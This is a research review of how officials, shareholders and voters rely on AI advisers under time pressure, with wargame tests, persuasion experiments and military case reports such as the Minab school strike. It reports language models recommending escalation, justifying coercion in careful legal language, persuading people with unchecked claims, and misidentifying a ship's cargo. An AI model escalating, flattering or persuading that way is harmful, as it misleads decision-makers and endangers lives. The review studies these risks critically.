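| Change | Average escalation score |
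|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Asked to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 |
| Asked to consider de-escalation | 2.76 |

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. But its starting score was lower than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if the two sets of scores are comparable. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that always recommended giving way would get an excellent score, even when a firm response would have stopped an invader.

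Instructions can also backfire. Lamparth and colleagues tested their briefing with and without a list of three presidential priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with not escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the list was included, perhaps because it gave more weight to protecting American lives.

Tests of a wider range of models also suggest that small changes in wording matter. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested became more escalatory when the scenario emphasised coercion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which foreign-policy recommendations varied widely between models and depended on which country was acting. Two officials could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis if they used different models or described the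 crisis differently.

### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne had models play leaders rather than advise them. The prompts gave each leader a personality and described one as willing to take high risks. People might instead ask a model adviser for several options and the dangers of each, and could then reject its answer, combine it with other advice or ask for something milder. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes a little closer to testing advice. It casts the model as a leader's strategic adviser and tests whether the language of the prompt changes its decision, but the model still selects the action and no leader considers its advice.

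Rivera and colleagues expect governments to use AI models as advisers before letting them act alone. They consider this safer, but warn that people may come to carry out the advice with little thought. How much an advisory model's aggressiveness matters depends on when people follow its advice.

Suppose that teams without an adviser would strike in 20 of 100 crises, and that an AI recommends striking in 60 of them, regardless of what the team thinks. If teams follow the AI in a quarter of the cases where they disagree with it, they will strike in 30. But people may resist advice to attack more than advice to wait, as the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* may have done. If teams followed the AI in only a tenth of the cases where it recommended a strike they opposed, but in half of the cases where it advised against a strike they favored, they would strike in about 21.

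The reasons an adviser gives could weaken that resistance. In one game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, the model Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the study's highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies. It justified coercive actions in legal and institutional language. An official who checked such advice only for false statements would find little wrong with it.

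## Evidence from votes, public officials and policy advice

Few experiments have tested AI advice on urgent questions of government, and none from 2026 appears to have asked people to vote on an emergency measure with and without an AI adviser. Most evidence on the legislator's problem comes from people in related positions, such as officials who use risk scores and shareholders who vote on thousands of proposals.

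Two studies from 2026 come closest. In *AI-Voyager*, participants read bills and wrote policy notes with help from a chatbot. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others could switch between several AI-generated perspectives. They then answered questions such as what the bill was about, what two of its important provisions were and who it might affect. Their answers can show whether they understood the bill, but not whether the chatbot would have changed their vote.

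The other study, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), tested decisions, though not votes or emergencies. In it, 69 people played an online "City Manager Game". They made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and forecast again. The advice supposedly came from an organisation's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When players had advice from both AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and divided the rest between the two. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some players didn't try to get it, and others tried but failed.

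The designers of an official adviser therefore can't know whether its user has also asked a chatbot. Suppose the right forecast is 100, the chatbot would say 120, and a user who asked both would average their answers. If the designers knew whether the user would ask the chatbot, they could adjust the advice to make the final forecast exactly 100. If they know only that the chance is one in two, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, which minimises the average squared error, leads to a final forecast of 96 without the chatbot and 108 with it. Such adjusted advice misleads anyone who takes it at face value. Giving the right figure and explaining the chatbot's mistake might be better, but the adviser in the model can send only a number.

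### Public officials and risk scores

In two experiments on public-sector decisions, researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which the researchers took as evidence against automation bias. But participants could still have followed both sources too often.

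The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence.

Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even when the algorithm treats both groups alike. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 10 of every 100 teachers in both the minority and the majority. If reviewers accept seven of the ten errors about minority teachers but only four of the ten about majority teachers, they introduce a bias that the algorithm didn't have. This bias wouldn't be visible in the average acceptance rate of 55 per cent.

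Officials also have intuitions from professional experience, which an AI's recommendation may contradict. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, sets out two theories about what happens then. Officials may abandon their own judgement because of automation bias, or confirmation bias may lead them to follow the AI mainly when it supports what they already think. If confirmation bias dominates, the AI would change few decisions, but it could make officials more confident in wrong ones.

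Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That could be sensible if they learn little from a middling score, but it also means that an error in an extreme score could do the most damage.

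In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public. Most often they combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, though, because people don't always do what they say they would, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation showed.

Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, argues that officials under time pressure default to algorithmic recommendations, and their work shifts from analysing cases to checking the algorithm's outputs and handling exceptions. Wu compared US child protection agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms, using data from 2010 to 2023. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but officials confirmed maltreatment in a substantially smaller share of them. Wu interprets this drop as a loss of capacity.

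Other explanations are possible. If confirmed cases fall from 200 to 150 per thousand investigations, officials may have missed 50 children who needed protection, or stopped making 50 false findings against parents. The algorithm may also have sent them different families to investigate. The records don't show which children needed protection, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. They also don't show an official deferring to a score.

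*Value alignment in the public sector* (2026) is a survey experiment on how management style and the way AI is presented affect officials' decisions. It was registered in June 2026 and is listed as ongoing.

### Shareholders and their advisers

Shareholder voting is the best-documented case of people relying on advice to decide many questions. Shareholders vote on directors, executives' pay and proposals from other shareholders. Large investors face tens of thousands of these votes a year, and many therefore pay firms called proxy advisers to recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

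These votes are rarely emergencies, but their number creates time pressure. If 20 analysts had three months to decide on 20,000 proposals, each analyst would have about half an hour per proposal.

It is hard to measure how far investors follow the advice. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) cites earlier research in which recommendations had a significant effect on shareholder support. It classifies a mutual fund as an active voter if the fund departed from ISS on more than 5 per cent of votes in the previous year, so a fund that agreed with ISS 94 per cent of the time would count as active. But agreement does not prove influence. If a fund and an adviser each independently supported 90 per cent of proposals, they would agree on about 82 per cent.

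Lee and Souther tested whether an AI could do the adviser's job. They gave a version of Meta's Llama model the text of shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, with the sponsor's arguments and management's reply. The model's recommendations matched those of ISS 71.7 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when it also had ISS's published voting guidelines.

The match was closest where the guidelines gave a firm rule and weakest where ISS said it would decide case by case. The share of case-by-case guidelines rose from less than 15 per cent in the earlier years of the sample to nearly 45 per cent by 2021. An AI may therefore imitate an adviser best when a written rule already settles the question, which is unlikely with an emergency bill.

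A 75 per cent match also doesn't show which adviser was right when the two disagreed. Lee and Souther found that shareholders gave more support to proposals Llama recommended, even after accounting for ISS's recommendation. When Llama recommended an environmental or social proposal, the company also had more environmental and social incidents the following year. However, Llama may have been trained on text written after some of the votes, which would make its advice look more predictive than it could have been at the time.

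Some disagreements between ISS and the AI may reflect pressure on ISS. When a company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a shareholder proposal that the AI supported. Managers almost always oppose these proposals, so the pattern would fit successful lobbying, but Lee and Souther stress that they can't establish the cause.

Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, judged votes by their effect on the company's value. They trained machine-learning models on earlier votes to predict how the share price would react if a proposal passed and if it failed. The AI recommended whichever result had the better predicted reaction. They tested the AI on close votes from 2020 to 2024, because investors can't easily predict those results and price them in beforehand.

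When the vote result matched the AI's recommendation, the company's shares did about one percentage point better over three days, after adjusting for wider market movements. Shares showed no such benefit when the result matched the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis. Shareholders' decisions matched the AI's recommendation 53 per cent of the time. Bakker and colleagues compare this with 28 per cent for ISS and 50 per cent for Glass Lewis, but those figures seem to show how often the firms agreed with the AI, not how often investors followed them.

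Bakker and colleagues can score votes by share price, a measure the legislator lacks, but it captures only one aim. Some shareholders will accept a lower price to reduce pollution. Bakker and colleagues therefore present the AI's recommendations as a benchmark for the cost of pursuing other aims, not as instructions. Their AI was more likely than the proxy advisers to oppose environmental and social proposals, whereas Lee and Souther's AI applied policies that ISS had written. Two systems sold as AI proxy advisers could recommend opposite votes even when both work as intended, because their designers gave them different goals.

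Neither study gave investors the AI's advice before they voted, so neither shows how people would use it. Investors have nevertheless begun to adopt such tools. *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026) reports that in early January one of the largest US financial institutions announced it would stop using outside proxy advisers and rely on an internal AI system to guide its votes.

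Sadowsky, a company director, argues that this moves human judgement earlier, to when people choose the system's data, decide how much each factor counts and set the rules for overriding the system. In one invented scenario, an AI system confuses a board's chair with a former executive of the same name who was involved in a scandal. The board learns of the mistake only from the vote, and has no analyst to call with a correction. If a human adviser made the same mistake, the company could phone them. A legislature that adopted a shared AI adviser would need a way to correct such mistakes before an emergency vote.

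### AI agents that cast the vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations are online organisations governed by the people who hold their digital tokens, usually with one vote per token. These organisations can control billions of dollars, yet often fewer than 10 per cent of eligible members take part in a vote. Many proposals are also long and technical, so it is attractive to have an AI agent that can read and vote on all of them.

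In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built such an agent and tested it on 3,383 past proposals from eight organisations. For each proposal, it gathered the text, forum discussion, voting records and market data, then chose an option and explained why. The researchers report that its choices aligned strongly with the actual results.

That alignment may be less impressive than it sounds. The agent was given data on how the voting had developed and on changes in token prices from three days before the vote to three days after it. Nobody has such data when a live vote begins, and the agent could have inferred some results from them. Capponi and colleagues also told the agent to choose whatever best served the organisation's long-term growth but scored it on agreement with the voters, so correctly disagreeing with them would have lowered its score.

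An agent can also agree with the result of a vote but with very few of the voters. If three members hold 60 per cent of the tokens and 97 members share the rest, an agent can match the result while disagreeing with 97 of the 100 voters. Capponi and colleagues therefore compare the agent's choice with that of the majority of voters as well as the majority of tokens.

*Generative AI voting* (2026) tested AI stand-ins for people who don't vote by simulating more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The AI's choices were more consistent in simple majority votes than on complex ballots that ask voters to express several preferences. An emergency bill usually needs only a yes-or-no vote, which is easier for the AI. But an AI that chooses consistently can still repeatedly misjudge what a person would want in a crisis they have never considered.

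These agents make the final choice, so they are not AI advisers as defined here. They could become advisers if members saw the agent's choice and reasons before voting. Experiments would then need to test whether members who had previously abstained read the proposal or just approved the recommendation.

### Chatbots as political advisers

Voters already ask chatbots about politics. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports a test run in the last week of a snap election in Japan. To see what advice voters might get, the researchers created 36,300 fictional voters with different genders, regions and political views, and asked several AI models which party each should support.

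Changing a voter's position on one issue shifted the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's gender or region shifted them by 0.5 to 7 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to the voter's stated views, as a good adviser should. But they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although several other parties held broadly similar positions on the issues tested. Four parties might suit a voter about equally well, and the voter would hear of only one. The Communist Party's small size, about 0.9 per cent of seats in the lower house, doesn't make it a bad match.

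Free Systems suggests that the cause is what the models can read. The Communist Party publishes a free daily newspaper online, while Japan's major newspapers increasingly block the software that collects text for AI companies. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models always classified major newspapers and broadcasters correctly but often labelled the party's site as independent journalism. The explanation is plausible, but to test it, the researchers would have to give the models equal access to all these sources.

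The legislator could face a similar problem. On the day the government introduces an emergency bill, its press release may be the longest free account of what the bill does. An AI that treats the press release as neutral reporting could write a summary that contains no false statements but leaves out the critics' arguments.

Free Systems proposes that an AI adviser accept a voter's values as stated but check politicians' claims against their records and other evidence. It should also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and admit when it doesn't know enough. For the legislator, the AI could check whether a minister can renew the powers and report whether similar restrictions worked elsewhere. It would leave the legislator to decide how much liberty to give up for a given reduction in risk.

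No real voters took part in the Japanese test, so it shows what the models recommended and not whether anyone would have obeyed.

### Following advice and changing one's mind

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of this group said they had followed its advice.

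In the comparison group, which had talked to the chatbot about hobbies and interests, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed its advice. Talking about a personal problem raised this share by about 16 percentage points but brought no lasting improvement in well-being over talking about hobbies.

Participants reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even when an AI grader rated the stakes as high, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it. This doesn't show overreliance, because much of the advice may have been good and the study didn't test whether participants would reject wrong advice. The findings also rely on self-reports.

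Little of this trial's evidence applies to an official under a deadline, because participants chose the topic, had weeks to act and were not accountable to anyone for the result. An official may have to defend the decision in public and may hear opposing advice from colleagues. The trial does weaken the reassuring assumption that people will automatically become more sceptical of a chatbot when a decision matters more.

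An AI can also change people's views on public policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows the effects relative to a chat unrelated to politics.

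| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | How much further AI shifted opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Extra coaching, which let them practise against the AI, did not reliably improve their results. In the fourth experiment, the AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, relative to what people gave without any appeal.

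The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. This is a risk for the legislator, who may have time to read 37 claims but not to check them.

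How far the result applies depends on the deadline. Reading six 294-word replies takes about seven minutes, so the officer with three minutes could not have such a conversation, while the legislator, who has until evening, could. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but the legislator would vote before it faded.

Legislators may still be harder to persuade than online volunteers, because they answer to parties and voters and may know more about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The AI in these experiments was also told to persuade people, whereas an AI adviser would normally be told to inform them. The results show what could happen if a developer, lobbyist or hostile government changed those instructions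 without the legislator knowing.

### Building advisers before the emergency

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that officials may soon face many emergencies in quick succession. They estimate that total AI research effort could keep growing at least 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

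Such progress would force decisions about new weapons, concentrations of political power, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

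They reject the idea that people can leave all these problems to a future superintelligence, because some decisions will have to be made before a trustworthy one exists, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before then. They therefore propose, among other things, starting now to build and test AI tools for forecasting, reasoning, negotiation and advice on decisions, so that the tools are in wide use when the pace picks up.

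MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade is the most disputable part of their argument, since slow experiments, scarce materials or political resistance could hold progress back. But the case for preparing early doesn't depend on progress that fast, because even an ordinary emergency bill leaves too little time to learn how an AI adviser fails. The harder problem is that designers can test an adviser only on decisions people already understand, while MacAskill and Moorhouse most want to use it for unprecedented ones.

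Goldhaber makes a more hopeful case in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. If people trust AI advisers, if the advisers earn that trust by reliably finding the truth, and if people can trust the reasoning of one another's advisers, then the advisers would warn of a runaway AI race if it were dangerous. Governments and the public could then coordinate on the warning, because each would know the others had heard it too.

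Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, one of which is bias. AI companies have an incentive to build advisers that play down catastrophic risks, and an adviser might flatter its user's existing beliefs. Goldhaber responds to these doubts by arguing that trust depends on evaluations, audits and shared institutions, which people can still choose to build. An audit like the Japanese test can expose a bias when auditors know what balanced advice is. But shared methods of reasoning could lead every government's adviser to make the same mistake, as with a panel of AI advisers built on one model.

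Another objection is that developers may falsely claim that their AI is truthful, which Goldhaber calls "truth-washing". Users are unlikely to catch this themselves, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor at detecting false claims. Outside testing is a better answer, but testers can certify only what they can check. They could establish that an adviser reports expiry clauses correctly in 99 bills out of 100, but not, in the same way, that it gives wise advice on the rights of digital beings.

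The third objection is that people who rely on advisers could gradually lose control of decisions, even if they still cast every vote. Sadowsky describes something similar in shareholder voting, where a service meant to help investors coordinate their judgement increasingly replaced it. Supporters of AI advisers can answer that refusing advice doesn't preserve much control either, since a legislator who votes on 300 unread pages has little idea of what they are deciding. An adviser gives that legislator more control if they use it to find the renewal clause and then read the clause themselves, but less if they ask only how to vote.

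Goldhaber also worries that building trustworthy advisers may take longer than building more capable ones. That is a reason to start early, but it also means that an emergency could arrive when nobody has properly tested the only adviser good enough to be useful. Governments could decide in advance which questions officials may put to such a system, and which of its answers a person must check before a vote.

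## Case reports from military decisions

Military case reports have large gaps because governments keep records secret and journalists depend on whoever is willing to talk. In the two oldest cases, the warnings came from automated systems that predate modern AI, but people faced the same choice between acting on a machine's assessment and waiting for better evidence.

### Petrov and the missile warning of 1983

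On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and it marked the warning as highly reliable. American missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes to report an attack in time for his superiors to respond. He correctly decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

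Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar showed no missiles, though it could not have detected any until later in their flight.

A made-up example shows how much the small number of missiles could matter. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. If an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is roughly one in 100. Now suppose that only one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while every false alarm would show only a few. The chance of a real attack then falls to about one in 5,000.

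Petrov later described his decision as a guess with about even odds. If the attack had been real, it would have left Soviet leaders with several fewer minutes to respond.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that he decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov said in later interviews that he telephoned them and reported a malfunction, which would have given them a chance to question him. He also may not have prevented a nuclear war, as people sometimes claim he did. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

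### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires at incoming aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked an object that its computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have shown its crew more of the surrounding air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen in the jet.

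A British military inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for engaging such missiles. But their training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms, and the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had targeted him. He fired at the radar and hit it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

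A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. The two shootdowns were about one per 20,000 flights, so a trial with a few hundred aircraft would probably not have revealed the problem.

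A Patriot crew that doubts its system, as Petrov doubted his, and waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose the radar and their lives. A working identification signal or a link to other radars would have given the crews more evidence within the same minute. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and argue that doctrine and training also affect how far crews defer to similar technology.

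### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report, produced with the help of a chatbot, had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, place the incident in the spring, during the war with Iran. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, and the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relay the sequence that CNN's sources described:

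1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, which led to the conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
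4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake.

The first use of AI introduced the error, and the second made it harder to notice. A chatbot's claim seems less in need of checking in a standard report than on an analyst's screen, because the report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has already checked it. Military decision-makers are also used to treating such reports as reliable.

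Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. It is a less accurate description of the officials who prepared the boarding, because they apparently did not know they were relying on AI. Training them to be wary of machines would have helped only if the report had disclosed how the analyst reached the conclusion.

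Analysts also made such mistakes before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. Veteran officials told CNN that AI had also increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust AI.

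The whole account rests on unnamed sources, four of whom told CNN how far the preparations had gone. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on CNN, so they do not confirm it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

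One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done. American troops might have boarded the ship, found nothing and left after a diplomatic protest, or Chinese forces might have fired on them. Officials caught the mistake, so the case also shows that a human check worked. But without knowing what prompted them to look again, we can't tell whether they were following a procedure or were lucky.

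### Israel's Lavender system

The dispute over Lavender concerns thousands of decisions. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used this AI system to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets in Gaza. According to Keating's summary, the report claimed that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The magazine also reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

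The army rejected this description and said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the magazine's figures are right and the error rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because most of the people mistaken for fighters would have been men. To catch more of them, reviewers would have needed information that helped distinguish fighters from other men.

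The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The army could have designed Lavender as one source among several, and busy officers could have used it as a target list because they had no time to consult the others. Records of how long officers spent on each name, which other sources they checked and how many names they rejected would help show how they used it. An error rate of 10 per cent is hard to judge without the error rate for officers working unaided.

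### How the Minab school became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The main accounts come from Bloomberg's interviews with officials, most of them unnamed, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises separate reporting by CNN. Together they give this sequence:

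| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school site and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were part of one compound. |
| By 2016 or 2017 | Walls or fences and separate entrances divided the school from the base. |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. |
| 2019 | A US analyst recorded changes at the site in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. |
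| After 2019 | Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. |
| February 2026 | The site went into the Maven Smart System under its old classification and became a recommended target for the first day. |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school and its grounds. |

By the day of the strike, the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Anyone who had searched for the school online could have found the mistake. The official database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Its planned replacement is years behind schedule.

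The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to finalise targets. The deadline differed from the Patriot crew's because the US did not need to hit the school site at a particular minute. Planners had chosen it in the hope of paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond.

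Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Target vetting, a separate process that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is officially optional, though one former intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the vetting evidently did not correct the school's record.

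Having people check every target would have taken much more labour than using software, but it would have been possible. If we assume that one person needs ten minutes to compare a target with recent images and public maps, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. Difficult sites could take far longer. Even so, the lack of a check seems to have been partly a decision about staff and priorities.

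### What Maven contributed

Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data so that military staff can find targets and coordinate operations. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

The school was already wrongly classified as a naval base in the data, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven mistook it for one in an image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It remains unclear how much Maven's ranking affected the choice of this target and how many people looked at the recommendation.

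Officials gave Bloomberg a different reason for blaming AI, saying that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying weaknesses in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission like those of Skitka's students. However, the students' aid was supposed to announce events, and Maven may not have been designed to flag problems with intelligence at all.

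According to SAN's summary of CNN's reporting, the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were old and needed review. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike.

Both accounts could be true. Staff working in Maven may never have seen the warnings, while commanders who knew about them may have overruled them. Warnings on a large share of the records would also have been easy to dismiss, just as an air-defence officer stops reacting to false alarms. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Software that checks for old data would help people who assumed somebody had already checked, but it would do little to stop commanders who saw a warning and went ahead because they were in a hurry.

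The same wrong record could have caused the strike without any AI. Staff working for hours from the old database might also have put the school on the list, since earlier reviewers had failed to correct the record. That slower process might instead have produced fewer targets for the first day and left the school off. Maven therefore probably mattered most because it let people approve so many targets so quickly.

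### How many people died in Minab

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, cited by SAN | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian state media, cited by SAN | At least 182, including 14 teachers | At least 168 |

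Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives another Iranian count, of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls, and 95 injured.

The number 168 is the total death toll in one count and the number of children killed in two others. Somebody may have misreported the total as the number of children, which would explain why Amnesty and Bloomberg both put the number of children near 120. None of the sources confirms this. All the counts are consistent with at least 150 deaths, including at least 120 children.

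### The inquiries and the changes since

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike on the Iranian school, according to officials involved in the inquiry. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible (recounted in Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead a full investigation. Investigators submitted their report in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, but Centcom kept it under review. In July, President Trump said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

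By mid-October, the Pentagon had still not released the report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay it until after the elections at the earliest, though officials had not settled the timing. Senators had already tried to force its release by blocking money for the defence secretary's travel, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it.

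In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. These findings concern legal duties and don't establish how much Maven influenced the people who approved the target.

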